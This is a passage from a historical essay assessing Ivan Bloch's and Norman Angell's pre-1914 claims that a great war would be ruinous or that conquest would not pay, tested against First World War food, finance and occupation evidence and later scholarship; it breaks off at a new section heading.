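The British blockade tightened only gradually, and Germany's neutral neighbours kept selling it food for more than two years, as Stead had expected. Even so, prices rose quickly. In Berlin, milk went from 12 to 33 pfennigs a litre in 1915, and that October crowds smashed shop windows and fought the police over the price of butter. The potato harvest failed in 1916, and many townspeople lived largely on turnips the following winter. At its lowest, the official ration supplied only about 1,000 calories a day. The German authorities later blamed the blockade for 763,000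 civilian deaths, though several estimates made since then are much lower.

The loss of imports was only part of the trouble. Broadberry and Harrison trace the rest to German farms, in a sequence that Bloch had half foreseen:

1. The army took young men and horses, so it cost more to grow each ton of food. Bloch had predicted this.
2. Explosives and fertiliser both require nitrates, which Europe had mostly imported. The army had first call on what remained, and the soil got less. Bloch did not mention this to Stead.
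3. Factories turned to war work and stopped making the cloth and metal goods that peasants bought with their earnings, so peasants had less reason to sell.
4. The government fixed low prices for food to protect townspeople and its own budget. Farmers then sold even less, or sold on the black market.

The last two steps explain why a country could have enough food while its cities went hungry. They also show that rationing on the continent shared out the food that reached the towns, but the low prices that went with it led farmers to send less.

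Britain looked far more exposed. Bloch compared it to a besieged fortress with three months' bread, and thought that a single cruiser on a trade route could raise prices enormously. In April 1917 German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, and the head of the Royal Navy, Admiral Jellicoe, told the Americans that Britain could not go on if such losses continued. The navy then began escorting merchant ships in convoys, and the losses fell. The government had also offered farmers higher prices, and they grew more. This was easier because British farming had shrunk so much before the war that plenty of land lay unused.

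Bloch assumed that the more a country relied on trade and specialised labour, the sooner war would break it, but richer economies adapted better. Broadberry and Harrison compared nineteen countries and colonies, allowing for their distance from the front and how long they fought. For each additional $1,000 of income per head (in 1990 prices), states mobilised on average about seven percentage points more of their men aged 15 to 49. Richer countries also supplied more guns and aircraft per soldier.

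### Why Russia did not hold out longest

Bloch told Stead that Russia could perhaps face a great war better than any other country. It fed itself and exported four million tons of grain a year, which would stay in the country during a war. He estimated that mobilisation would take 17 per cent of the peasants, and that the others could make up the loss by working on Sundays. This would nearly be enough, since 83 per cent of the workers would do about 97 per cent of the usual labour if they worked seven days instead of six. According to Eurozine, Bloch predicted that Russia's economy would be the first to collapse, but this is hard to reconcile with what he told Stead. *Economy and Society of Tsarist Russia towards the Future Total War* (2015) supports the account he gave Stead, as it reports that Bloch thought a poor population could bear more hardship and that socialist revolution was a greater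 danger in western Europe.

For about a year and a half, the figures seemed to support Bloch. In 1915 Russian output was still at 96 per cent of its pre-war level, while German output had fallen to 81 per cent. Russian output then fell to 80 per cent in 1916 and 68 per cent in 1917. Russia had grain, but much of it stayed in the villages because the state paid peasants too little and they could buy little with the money. Broadberry and Harrison quote a contemporary, Meyendorff, who called this the peasants' "secession from the economic fabric of the nation". Overloaded railways could not bring enough of the remaining grain to the northern cities.

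Bloch had most of the elements of this explanation. He told Stead that an army's use of the railways would make it hard to move food "even within the limits of Germany or of Russia". But when he judged Russia's strength, he compared the harvest with the number of people to feed and left out the problem of moving grain from villages to towns.

Bloch qualified his forecast by arguing that Russia would be strong only in defence and that its poverty gave it even more reason to avoid the strain of a great war. Within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1914, Russian armies invaded East Prussia and Austrian Galicia.

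### Hunger, defeat and revolution

The Russian Revolution matched Bloch's prediction more closely than any other event of the war. In March 1917 women textile workers in Petrograd went on strike and demanded bread, other workers joined them, and the garrison changed sides. The Tsar abdicated within a week. The new government kept fighting, but the Bolsheviks overthrew it in November and signed an armistice in December, so the Allies lost a great power to unrest at home, as Bloch had feared.

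In Austria-Hungary, a cut in the flour ration set off mass strikes in January 1918, and the empire broke apart that autumn. It had lasted longer than its reputation suggests. According to VoxEU, the historian Tamás Vonyó found that its economy began to falter only after the summer of 1916.

The German case is harder to assess. Broadberry and Harrison argue that Germany's economy failed but its army, still on foreign soil, did not. Their argument is close to Bloch's prediction, but it gives too little weight to the order of events. The naval mutiny that began the revolution came a month after the army's commanders had admitted that they could not win. Hunger had worn down support for the monarchy, and news of the defeat then destroyed what was left.

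Britain, France and Italy also had strikes, and Turin had bread riots in August 1917, but their governments survived. The states that had revolutions were also losing the war, so it is difficult to separate the effect of hunger from that of defeat.

It is also unclear how much endurance depends on supplies. Bloch thought the toughness of civilians would matter more than anything else in deciding a modern war. Broadberry and Harrison treat morale largely as a product of resources, so that only richer states could repair a lapse in it. When they and their colleagues took a similar approach to the Second World War, the historian Richard Overy objected that they had left no room for moral and political causes. German output figures give his objection some support. Output fell by almost a fifth in the first two years of the First World War and then hardly changed, yet the monarchy survived the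 hungry winter of 1916–17 and lasted until late 1918. Bloch was right that endurance mattered, but he underestimated how much civilians could endure, as he had with soldiers.

### Ruinous but not impossible

When Bloch called a great war impossible "except at the price of suicide", he was claiming both that it would ruin the states that fought it, including the winners, and that those states could not sustain it long enough to win.

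There is strong evidence for the first claim, at least on the continent. More than nine million soldiers died. The Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies fell during the war or at its end, and the Ottoman sultanate followed in 1922. France won, yet Broadberry and Harrison estimate that it lost more than half of its pre-war national wealth, against about 15 per cent for Britain. Among the European countries they compare, the fastest-growing belligerent between 1913 and 1929 only matched the slowest-growing neutral. The United States is the clear exception. Its output rose during the war, it lost about one person in a thousand, and it ended the war as Europe's creditor.

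Bloch was wrong about how long states could sustain a war. He never said when they would collapse, which makes his prediction hard to test, but he doubted that governments could feed their people and pay their armies even for the two years that soldiers expected a war to last. The First World War lasted more than four years, and the winners were still increasing their effort when it ended.

Bloch's prediction of ruin came true partly because he was wrong that states would run out of money. Governments could tax, borrow, print money and ration food, so they kept fighting until the damage reached the scale he had feared. If the money had run out in 1915, the war would have ended with far fewer dead, and the Tsar might have kept his throne.

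## Angell's argument that conquest no longer pays

Unlike Bloch, Angell supposed that one side had won a complete victory, and asked whether its people would be any richer. He thought they would not, so he called war futile, though not impossible.

### The doctrine and the argument against it

Before 1914 most writers on armaments assumed that a nation's prosperity depended on its military power. In *The Great Illusion*, Angell (1910) collected examples of this view from several countries. Baron Karl von Stengel, a German delegate to the Hague conference of 1899, wrote that economic power ultimately depends on political power. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American admiral and historian of sea power, held that industry drives a nation to seek markets and then to control them by force, for which it acquires a navy and bases. Frederic Harrison, a British philosopher who had opposed militarism for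 forty years, told The Times that a successful invasion would destroy Britain's trade and its ability to feed forty million people.

Angell noticed that most peace campaigners accepted this doctrine too. They condemned war as immoral, like theft, but conceded that the victor profited from it. He thought this was why they convinced so few people, and he set out to show that conquest brought the victor no profit.

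He limited the claim to wars between industrial states in settled country. Roman armies had brought home slaves, and the Normans had shared out English land, but the telegraph and the division of labour had since changed what wealth consisted of, mostly within the last forty years. His argument has four steps:

1. Wealth in an industrial country rests on credit and contract. A railway share is worth what people expect the railway to earn, which depends on customers, suppliers and lenders keeping their promises.
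2. A conqueror who confiscates property breaks those promises and destroys credit. Because the banks of different countries lend to one another, the collapse reaches the conqueror's own banks and costs more than the loot is worth.
3. A sensible conqueror must therefore leave property with its owners.
4. The conqueror has then annexed the owners along with the property, so nobody in the conquering country is any richer.

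Angell compared conquest to multiplying a number by *x* and then dividing by *x*. He said Londoners would gain nothing if the London County Council annexed Hertfordshire.

Ceadel's article in 1914-1918-Online divides Angell's case into two arguments, one that credit is fragile and the other that wealth belongs to individuals, not territories. He thinks the second was unwise because it has a pacifist corollary. If a country gains nothing by taking a province, it also loses nothing when a province is taken from it, so any money it spends on defending the province is wasted.

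### The looted bank and the crisis of 1914

Angell took his best-known example from a newspaper reader who had imagined German soldiers emptying the vaults of the Bank of England. The Bank held the reserves of the other British banks, so depositors everywhere would rush to withdraw their money, and every bank would stop paying. The trouble would spread abroad through bills on London, which were promises by London firms to pay in a few months. A merchant who shipped coffee from Brazil to Hamburg commonly took payment as such a bill, which he could sell at once for cash. Companies all over the world held these bills, which would become worthless. Interest rates would jump and share prices would fall in Berlin as well as London, and the German general would find that his own bank balance had vanished. German financiers would then press their government to respect British property.

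He also reversed the example and imagined a British fleet seizing the port of Hamburg. The bonds and shares secured on the port become worthless, the German banks that hold them fail, and British banks suffer because the German banks owe them money. Nobody will buy the docks or lend cheaply to repair them, because the government has already cancelled the titles once. The British can make the port profitable only by giving it back to its owners.

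The connections Angell described were evident in the American banking panic of 1907, when London drew gold from seventeen countries to supply New York and the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 7 per cent.

In the summer of 1914, financial panic reached London without any looting and before Britain had entered the war. Foreign debtors could not pay some £350 million of bills, so the firms that had guaranteed those bills faced ruin. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July, and the Bank of England raised its rate from 3 to 10 per cent in three days. Angell had been right that financial disorder would cross frontiers at once, but it took even less to start than he had suggested.

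But governments repaired the damage much faster than Angell expected. The British government kept the banks shut until 7 August, postponed payment of debts and issued its own £1 and ten-shilling notes. It then guaranteed the Bank of England against losses on the bills the Bank bought. By 8 August the Bank's rate was back to 5 per cent. In Germany, new state loan offices lent against securities. The Glasgow economist Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, wrote that the financial system had broken down but was "not beyond repair". Angell had likened credit to a body's nerves, but Jones thought it was more like a factory's driving machinery, which engineers can mend.

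War also removed a deterrent to confiscation. Germany lost its London credit when Britain declared war, whether or not it seized British gold, so the threat of losing that credit could no longer protect British property. Both sides seized enemy assets. The British wound up the London branches of German banks, and the American government took over German firms and patents and auctioned Bayer's American business in December 1918. Lenders kept using New York despite these seizures, and it came out of the war as a rival to London. But lenders punished the Bolsheviks for repudiating Russia's debts to all foreign creditors in 1918, and the Soviet government could raise hardly any long-term loans abroad for decades.

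### Alsace-Lorraine and the price of bonds

Angell's example of a worthless annexation was Alsace-Lorraine. A critic in the *Daily Mail* had valued the province at $330 million and said that Germany now received the $40 million a year it would have yielded under French taxes. Angell replied that interest on the capital value would be only about $15 million a year, and that the province contributed about $5.6 million to the imperial treasury. This was its share of a levy on all the German states, and Alsatians paid the same amount per head as Prussians. Germany also bore the cost of holding the province.

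The $5.6 million figure understates what the treasury received, because the German Empire raised most of its revenue from customs and excise duties, which Alsatians also paid. This doesn't vindicate the *Daily Mail*'s claim, since the empire also spent money in the province. Iron is a bigger problem for Angell's argument. He argued that Germany owed its industrial growth less to the victory of 1870 than to other causes, among them the Thomas-Gilchrist process, which allowed steelmakers to use ore rich in phosphorus. Yet most of that ore lay in the part of Lorraine that Germany had annexed. By 1913 Lorraine supplied about three-quarters of the iron ore mined in Germany.

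Angell could have answered that German steelmakers could simply buy the ore, and by 1914 several of them owned mines on the French side of the frontier. That is a good answer in peacetime, but once war had stopped trade between the two countries, it mattered a great deal which army held the mines.

Angell used the bond market as evidence that small states were at least as safe as large ones. The table adds the yield, the interest a buyer would earn at each price.

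| Government bond | Price | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian 3 per cent | 96 | 3.1% |
| German 3 per cent | 82 | 3.7% |
| Norwegian 3½ per cent | 102 | 3.4% |
| Russian 3½ per cent | 81 | 4.3% |

Investors had no sentimental reason to prefer Belgium, so Angell concluded that they knew nobody could confiscate its wealth. Critics answered that treaties protected Belgium's neutrality. Angell replied that the same people usually dismissed treaties as waste paper, and that a treaty could not give Belgium the power and influence that were supposed to make nations rich.

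The bond prices are good evidence against the doctrine that prosperity requires power, but weak evidence that wealth was safe from confiscation. A bond's price also depends on how much the state has borrowed and how likely it is to have a revolution, as Russia had in 1905. Elsewhere in the book Angell gives the price of French 3 per cent bonds as 98, which means that France, with one of the largest armies in the world, could borrow slightly more cheaply than Belgium.

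### Trade and colonies

Angell thought navies did as little for trade as armies did for wealth. Britain could build fifty battleships and not sell one more penknife. If a British and a German salesman both offered cutlery to a merchant in Argentina, the merchant would compare their goods and prices, not their countries' fleets. Swiss firms were taking business away from British firms in Canada, and Norway, with hardly any navy, had nearly three times as much carrying trade per head as Britain. Conquest would not remove competitors either, because if Germany annexed Holland, Dutch merchants would keep competing from inside the German tariff wall.

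These points hold in peacetime, although Norwegian ships sailed on routes that the Royal Navy did much to keep safe. Angell also said that a navy could not destroy a rival's trade, but within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1914 the Royal Navy had captured Germany's merchant ships or driven them into port, and German trade outside Europe almost stopped. He was closer to the truth in saying that the victor would not inherit the loser's trade. Much of what Germany lost in Latin America and Asia went to American and Japanese firms, which also took markets from Britain.

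Angell argued that Britain did not own colonies such as Canada and Australia in any useful sense. They paid no tribute, put duties on British goods and claimed the right to stay out of Britain's wars. His best example was the Transvaal. Britain had given the Boers' treatment of British Indians as one of its reasons for going to war with them. It spent $1.25 billion conquering them, then let the self-governing Transvaal keep the same rules against Indians. Angell concluded that Britain had less influence over the Transvaal as a colony than it had when the Transvaal was a foreign state.

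He asserted that the colonies London ruled directly were not very different, which is much harder to believe. In the Congo, agents of the Belgian king Leopold II had made him a fortune by forcing villagers to collect rubber. Even the self-governing colonies gave Britain a benefit that Angell had not counted, which was men for its wars. Canada sent more than 400,000 men overseas between 1914 and 1918, and India, which unlike Canada had no right to refuse, sent over a million.

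### Two indemnities

Angell's critics often pointed to the five billion francs ($1 billion) that Germany took from France after the war of 1870–71. The economist Robert Giffen estimated in 1872 that Germany had gained a net $870 million from the war.

Angell replied that the money had harmed Germany. It pushed up German prices, so German exporters lost business while French exporters gained it, and it fed speculation that ended in the crash of 1873. Through 1875 the bank rate in Berlin was between 4 and 6 per cent, against 3 per cent in Paris. Deposits in Germany's state savings banks fell by about a fifth between 1872 and 1877, while French deposits rose by about as much. Bismarck complained in 1879 that France was coping with hard times better than Germany.

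The indemnity probably did make the German boom worse, but Vienna crashed before Berlin in 1873, and New York crashed too, though neither Austria nor the United States had received an indemnity. Angell also counted the rise in French exports as part of the damage. German manufacturers did suffer from the competition, but German customers got the goods, and the exports were one of the ways Germany collected its money, because a country can pay a foreign debt of this size only by sending goods abroad or giving up foreign investments.

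Angell also replied that the cost of extra soldiers had used up the indemnity. By his figures, France enlarged its army after the war and Germany had to add 100,000 men in response, at a cost of at least $1 billion over forty years, or $25 million a year. But Germany had received its $1 billion at the start, and at 4 per cent interest it would have earned $40 million a year, more than enough to cover those soldiers. Angell's case is stronger if the cost of the wider arms race is included, though nobody can say how much of that cost the war of 1870 caused.

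This reply also changes the claim. Jones observed that "economically futile" may mean that conquest brings in nothing, or that it brings in less than it costs. He took Angell to mean that it brings in nothing, and thought this was false. Jones believed a war of conquest could bring some gain, but that the expected gain was considerably less than the cost of the war.

The reparations that the Allies demanded from Germany after 1918 came much closer to what Angell would have predicted. In 1921 the Allies set the total at 132 billion gold marks. By most estimates they had received about 20 billion when payments ended in 1932. To earn the money, Germany would have had to export far more, and the countries demanding payment did not want those exports. In the late 1920s Germany borrowed more abroad, chiefly from Americans, than it paid in reparations, and it later defaulted on much of that debt.

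France, by contrast, had paid its indemnity in full by September 1873, ahead of schedule. The sum was smaller relative to national income, French investors readily lent their government the money, and German troops stayed on French soil until the last instalment. An indemnity is hard to collect, but how hard depends heavily on how much force the victor is willing to use and for how long.

### What occupiers have extracted

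Angell wrote that Belgium, "politically, might disappear to-morrow" and "her wealth would remain practically unchanged." The German occupation during the First World War showed that the Belgians and the French did have something to lose, whatever Angell thought about the futility of defence. The German army overran most of Belgium in August 1914 and occupied it for four years. The occupiers charged the country 40 million francs a month at first and 60 million by 1917. They requisitioned horses, metals and machinery, and forced about 120,000 Belgians to work, half of them in Germany. In northern France, the occupiers worked the iron mines and stripped factories.

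Germany got less out of Belgium than might have been expected from Belgian industrial capacity, partly for a reason that supports Angell. Belgian industry depended on imported materials and foreign customers, and the British blockade cut it off from both. Coal output held at roughly two-thirds of its pre-war level, but steelmaking had almost ceased by 1918. An American-led relief commission fed the population, which spared the occupiers that expense.

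When an accountant told Angell that the Germans could put the British on slave rations and keep the rest of what they earned, Angell replied that the earnings would disappear. Railways and music halls make profits because ordinary people travel and go out in the evening, so a conqueror who stops them spending destroys the dividends he came for. This assumes that the conqueror wants dividends, but a government at war wants coal, steel, food and labour, and it can get them by taxing the conquered people and spending the money itself.

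Germany did this to France in the Second World War. The French government at Vichy paid 20 million marks a day in occupation costs, at an exchange rate that greatly overvalued the mark, and the Germans used the francs to buy French goods. French owners mostly kept their factories. By one estimate, the payments took more than a third of French output in 1941 and more than half in 1943. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports the conclusion that this was probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact". Vichy paid far more, and faster, than Germany had in reparations after the First World War.

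The French case shows a gap in Angell's reasoning. He was right that a sensible conqueror leaves most property with its owners, but the conqueror can still gain by taxing the income from it. Germany had taxed Alsatians at the same rate as Prussians because it wanted them to become German, not because economics forced it to.

Liberman (1996) found in *Does Conquest Pay?* that a ruthless occupier could profit from conquering an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. His cases were German rule in both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He compared the share of the conquered economy that the occupier could mobilise with the share it mobilised at home. If a state devotes half of its own output to war and extracts a quarter of its victim's, the conquered economy is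 worth half as much to it as a domestic economy of the same size. Liberman thought it conservative to count a conquered country as worth half as much as a committed ally.

Liberman also argued that more developed societies are easier to exploit, because an occupier has more ways to coerce them and their people stand to lose more by refusing to co-operate. Many people had supposed that educated, nationalistic populations would be the hardest to exploit. Occupations failed to pay when the occupier lacked the will, had too little time, put strategic aims first, or held a country too poor to yield much. Danchev, in *Vassals can be good for you*, asked whether conquest paid in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. Those are reasonable doubts about conquest in general, but none of the four was a rich industrial economy under an efficient and ruthless occupier, the case Liberman described.

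His evidence refutes the claim that an occupier can extract nothing. It is weaker evidence on whether the war was worth fighting, because he compared what an occupation yielded with the cost of occupying and left out the cost of the conquest. Germany, for example, took a great deal from France after 1940 but was in ruins by 1945.

Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that the gains themselves have since fallen, at least where the conquered economy depends on knowledge. An occupier can post guards in a steelworks and count the steel, but cannot easily tell whether an engineer is trying to invent something. The controls on travel and communication that suppress resistance also slow research, and skilled people can often leave. Firms also now spread production across many countries, so an invader may capture a plant that is useless without parts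 and designs from elsewhere. Angell had made the same point about the division of labour, which has since gone much further. The argument does not apply to an oilfield or a copper mine, and Brooks did not claim that conquest had stopped paying everywhere.

### Security, position and honour

Mahan, one of Angell's main targets, replied in 1912 that armaments were not primarily for economic advantage and that "Nations are under no illusion as to the unprofitableness of war in itself." According to The Spectator's 1912 review of the book containing this reply, Mahan argued that successful war sometimes brings financial gain, but his chief point was that few wars have gain as their declared aim. In the American Civil War the issues were union and slavery. Mahan added that a court of arbitration in 1861 would have left slavery in place for generations, whatever it decided about secession.

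Mahan's view of security rested on the absence of any authority above states. Engelsberg Ideas' *The geopolitics and grand strategy of Alfred Thayer Mahan* explains that he expected agreements between states to work only while the stakes were small, and governments to rely on their own forces when they saw a threat to something important. Winston Churchill, then head of the British navy, appealed to honour. In a speech at Sheffield, which Angell quoted in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*, Churchill asked who could deny that martial virtues were vital to the "health and honour of every people".

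Soldiers took Angell seriously enough to invite him to speak at the Royal United Service Institution, where Bloch had spoken in 1901. Angell reprinted his address in *The Foundations of International Polity* (1914). In July 1914, the month in which five of the great powers began preparing for war, the Institution published a rebuttal by Sir Edmund Barrow, an Indian Army general. *The Fallacies of 'The Great Illusion'* (Barrow, 1914) disputed the theory that military power had become futile.

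Angell began his reply by pointing out that only four years earlier Mahan had written that it was vain to expect nations to act consistently from any motive but interest. Mahan now compared human motives to bronze, which is made of both copper and tin. Angell answered that if you take away the copper, you no longer have bronze. He didn't need to show that greed was the only cause of war, since removing one large cause would change relations between states a good deal.

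He then argued that the other motives also depend on beliefs, which people can correct. To Angell, a nation's interest meant better food, housing and schooling for most of its people, so pursuing it was neither sordid nor opposed to honour. He said arms races could not come from bursts of temper, because parliaments voted the money year after year, and Anglo-German rivalry had already lasted ten years. People had once fought to impose their religion, but gave it up when they saw that it did no good. Catholics and Protestants now lived in the same states, and Angell expected political quarrels to cut across borders in the same way, with each party finding allies abroad. He also argued that nobody needs defence unless somebody has a reason to attack. He wanted the Germans to see that they had no reason to invade, rather than the English to let them in.

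Angell's argument works well against the claim that arms races are simply human nature, and he was right that some governments hoped to profit from conquest. In September 1914, when the German government expected to win quickly, its chancellor approved a list of aims that included French iron ore, a crushing indemnity and a customs union under German leadership. Angell had called such gains illusory. His account of ideals is less convincing, because disputes over ideals could still lead to war between governments. The American Civil War had turned a moral quarrel within one state into a war between two governments, and in 1914 millions of South Slavs lived under Austro-Hungarian rule next door to a Serbian state that many of its nationalists hoped would unite them.

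The reply fails on security. It would work if every government had stopped believing in conquest and knew that all the others had too. A government unsure of its neighbours will still arm, and may attack while it is strong, even if it wants none of their wealth. Jones thought the economic case against war "simple and clear, but unimportant", because it would move few people who had other reasons to fight. On 19 July 1914, four days before Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia, ministers in Vienna agreed to annex no Serbian territory beyond small changes to the frontier, although they were willing to let Serbia's neighbours take some. Tisza had insisted on the limit because the Hungarians wanted no more Slav subjects.

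## Did Bloch and Angell say that war would not come?

Austria-Hungary's ministers chose war in July 1914 with little hope of profiting from it. Their choice is compatible with Angell's view that conquest does not pay, and it refutes him only if he also said that war would therefore not come. Many people think he did. The summary at the head of Heilbrunn's essay *The Case for Norman Angell* has him saying that economic interdependence had made war "obsolete", and Bloch has a similar reputation because of the English title of his book. Critics and admirers have both run together five claims about a war between great powers:

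1. It cannot be fought, because no state could keep it going.
2. It cannot be won, because neither side can defeat the other's army.
3. It cannot profit the victor.
4. Rational leaders will not start it.
5. It will not happen.

The outbreak of war in August 1914 directly contradicts only the claim that war would not come, and four years of fighting contradict the claim that states could not fight one. A war that nobody can win or profit from may still break out. Anyone who predicts peace because war is futile has to assume that leaders know what a war would do to them, care about this more than about anything they might gain or protect, and will not blunder into one.

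### What Bloch told Stead, and what he wrote himself

Bloch moved between several of these claims in a single conversation. He told Stead that the "real Utopians" were the people who still believed in war, and later that "There will be no war in the future". Stead pointed out that Bloch's talk of trenches and famine assumed that people would make war, so war must be possible. Bloch conceded at once that he did not "for a moment deny" that nations could plunge themselves into catastrophe. He then made the narrower claim that war was impossible "except at the price of suicide", which he said was perhaps a more accurate statement of his thesis.

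Bloch did not keep to it. Later in the conversation he said that such a war "cannot be waged at all, for no nation willingly commits suicide", which is a claim about rational leaders. But when Stead objected that nations do not always count the cost, Bloch agreed and gave the American Civil War as an example. By his figures, the United States could have bought and freed all its slaves for £160 million, at £200 each, but instead fought a war that cost £1,000 million. This example weakens the argument that the cost of war will prevent it. Bloch thought the bargain "could easily have been arranged", which was optimistic, since the slave states that stayed in the Union turned down Abraham Lincoln's offers of compensation in 1862.

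Bloch's own preface is more cautious. He wrote that everybody could see war would be ruinous, but that this "gives no sufficient guarantee that war will not break forth suddenly", even against the wishes of those who fight it. He counted only 227 years of peace in the 3,357 years up to 1861. He thought war would eventually become impracticable, but he gave no date and asked when governments and peoples would recognise this. He also told Stead that any nation buying up grain quickly would be a sign of danger, which suggests he was not sure of peace.

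English readers met the boldest version first, because Stead's introduction said that, according to Bloch, there was "no war to come" and war had become "a physical impossibility". Stead called his account of his conversations with Bloch a "free rendering", so the flat prediction of peace may be partly Stead's. Farrugia (2013) reports in *Failure of Imagination?* that the translator, R. F. C. Long, later complained that the English publishers had forced a "contradictory and easily falsifiable title" on Bloch. The edition published in Boston in 1899 kept the original title, *The Future of War*. Farrugia concludes that Bloch's readers, not Bloch, decided that war would disappear.

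That is a little too generous to Bloch, because his remark about suicide, if Stead reported it fairly, is a prediction that governments would hold back from war. But Bloch's concession that war could still happen is the more trustworthy part of the conversation, because Stead had good reason to present him as a prophet of peace and no reason to invent a retraction.

Some of Bloch's contemporaries understood him. Bertha von Suttner is said to have remarked that he was no more an apostle of peace than Newton was an apostle of gravitation. Major C. E. Webber, writing in the journal of the Royal United Service Institution in 1901, accepted that Bloch deserved a hearing but doubted that any European power would rely on the "common sense" of its neighbours. He expected "venal and gutter newspapers" to stir people up whatever the evidence. Webber was questioning whether leaders would be rational,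 which was the weakest point in Bloch's case. But the historian Hans Delbrück dismissed the book as an amateur's heap of material.

### Angell's denials and his loose language

Angell was much more consistent on whether war could happen. In his preface to the American edition of October 1913, he said that his argument was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", and that a solution depended on people in general coming to realise this. In a letter to a newspaper that March, he had said he thought war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely". *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (Wyne, 2014) quotes this letter and a later one replying to the New York Times, which had written in May 1915 that events had disproved Angell's books. He replied that he had never written a book to prove war impossible, and that such a book would have been "silly rubbish" because wars had been going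 on almost continuously while he wrote.

Angell had nevertheless made the mistake easy. His title does not say what the illusion is, and he uses the word "impossible" throughout the book, usually about what a conqueror can do. The synopsis calls it impossible for one nation to seize another's wealth or trade by force, and one chapter is headed "The Impossibility of Confiscation". In the 1910 edition Angell wrote that devastation on the scale Frederic Harrison feared from an invasion of Britain was "a physical impossibility", the same phrase that Stead had used about war itself. In the 1933 edition he wrote instead that an invader could not cause such damage without loss to himself. In The Spectator's *Prophecies of Norman Angell* (1933), a reviewer compared the two passages, thought the original an error, and regretted that Angell had not reprinted it unaltered with his own criticism.

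Angell's biographer, Martin Ceadel, traces the misunderstanding to faults of this kind. In *The founding text of International Relations?* (Ceadel, 2010), he argues that Angell did not predict peace, but that readers widely took his claim about the "disutility" of aggression to mean that aggression was impossible. He also finds that Angell's policy advice was ambiguous and changed between editions, six of which appeared in London between 1909 and 1938. Wyne quotes Ceadel's judgment that Angell's "loose and alarmist language" led people to think he was calling the danger of war an illusion, rather than its benefits.

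A few passages come close to predicting peace. In a note on France, Angell admitted that the Moroccan crisis of 1911 had revived aggressive nationalism there, but said that the revival was "already spending itself". In 1913, however, the French parliament lengthened military service from two years to three. Heilbrunn also attributes to Angell a remark from 1914, "There will never be another war between European powers", which Wyne repeats. If Angell said it, he contradicted his letter and preface of 1913. A single remark quoted without context is weak evidence against two explicit statements, but Angell was inconsistent enough on other matters that he could have made it.

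### How his promoters used the book

*The Great Illusion* had influential supporters and substantial funding. Farrugia puts its sales at more than two million copies, in twenty-five languages. According to Pedersen (2011), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foundation, spent about $36,000 on cheap foreign editions and in 1913 sent 2,000 copies of the German translation to university professors. The publishers advertised a speech by Sir Frank Lascelles, a former ambassador in Berlin, who said that the late king had told him about the book. Lascelles thought it would change the world's thinking in the future but was not yet "a question of practical politics".

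Lord Esher went further than Angell. Barbara Tuchman, in *The Guns of August* (1962), quotes him telling an audience of officers that the interlacing of nations made war "every day more difficult and improbable", whereas Angell had called it "extremely likely". But Esher did not act as if he were sure of his forecast. The Spectator (1912) reported that in a lecture at Cambridge that December he broadly endorsed Angell's thesis, but said he would regard Angell as "an enemy of our race and country" if it led the British to stop building their fleets.

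Angell met open hostility in Germany. When he spoke there in February 1913, student fraternities in Göttingen objected to the use of English at a German university, and in Berlin his supporters and opponents fought. Ruhle (2024) thinks the book's good sales hid how few Germans outside a small part of the political elite had any sympathy with pacifism. Angell later admitted that persuading the Germans would probably have taken several more years. In his autobiography he distinguished the book's "publishing success" from its "political failure", because he could see no effect on policy. Vieira (2014) thinks it misleading to call Angell a political failure.

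### Angell's answer to the Balkan War

In October 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro attacked Turkey and quickly conquered most of its European territory. In his speech at Sheffield, Churchill mocked those who "profess to know that the danger of war has become an illusion". The *Review of Reviews*, which Stead had edited until his death that April, ran an article called "The Débâcle of Norman Angell", which accused Angell of lulling the citizens of the great countries into false security.

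Angell replied before the end of the year with *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*, which opens with eleven numbered answers. He wrote that war was not impossible and that "no responsible Pacifist ever said it was". He said its likelihood depended on whether the parties to a dispute were wise or foolish. He complained that bishops, soldiers and statesmen seemed unable to distinguish calling a thing foolish from calling it impossible. He also refused to make predictions. When Field Marshal Lord Roberts, who was campaigning for conscription, claimed to know that Germany would strike as soon as it was ready, Angell answered that nobody could know what either Germany or England would do in ten years' time.

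It was harder for Angell to explain the Balkan states' war against Turkey, which seemed to be succeeding. He argued that the Turks had lived for four centuries by taxing people they had conquered, and that the Balkan states were using force to end this system. He compared them to the authorities of an American town who burned down a block of buildings to stop a fire started by arsonists. He argued that if the victors went on to exploit their new subjects or fight one another, they would share the fate of the Turks. In June 1913 Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece, and within weeks it had lost much of the territory it had won.

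That part of the reply was sound, but the rest is less convincing. Angell wrote both that war was futile and that this one would bring "immense benefits", and he attributed the contradiction to the use of one word for both attacking and resisting attack. The distinction is fair, but it lets him count any successful war as resistance. He also cited four hundred years of living off taxes as evidence that conquest does not pay, although this suggests that the conquerors profited. His reply would have been stronger if he had said, as he did elsewhere, that his argument applied to industrial states, and that the Balkans were remote from the trade and credit on which it depended.

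### Those who predicted peace, and those who predicted catastrophe

David Starr Jordan, a fish biologist and the first president of Stanford University, did predict that war would not come, as people say Angell did. In *War and Waste* (1913) he asked what to say of the great European war that always threatened and never came, and answered: "We shall say that it will never come. Humanly speaking, it is impossible." He argued that the bankers would not find the money and that industry could not keep up the fighting. Bloch had given similar reasons for his conclusion that a war would end in ruin.

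Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, had pictured war in much the same way but reached the opposite conclusion. In December 1887 he wrote that Germany's next war would be a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would strip Europe barer than a swarm of locusts would. It would compress the devastation of the Thirty Years' War into three or four years and bring famine, bankruptcy and the fall of dynasties. He called this the inevitable result of the arms race, and expected the workers to benefit in the end.

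The elder Moltke told the German parliament in May 1890 that the next war might last seven years or thirty, and he warned of woe to whoever started it. He was arguing for a larger army, because he believed only strong governments could keep the peace. Engels, Moltke, Bloch and Jordan largely agreed on how terrible a great war would be, but they disagreed about whether it would come because they had different ideas of who made the decisions and what those people wanted.

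### How to score a warning

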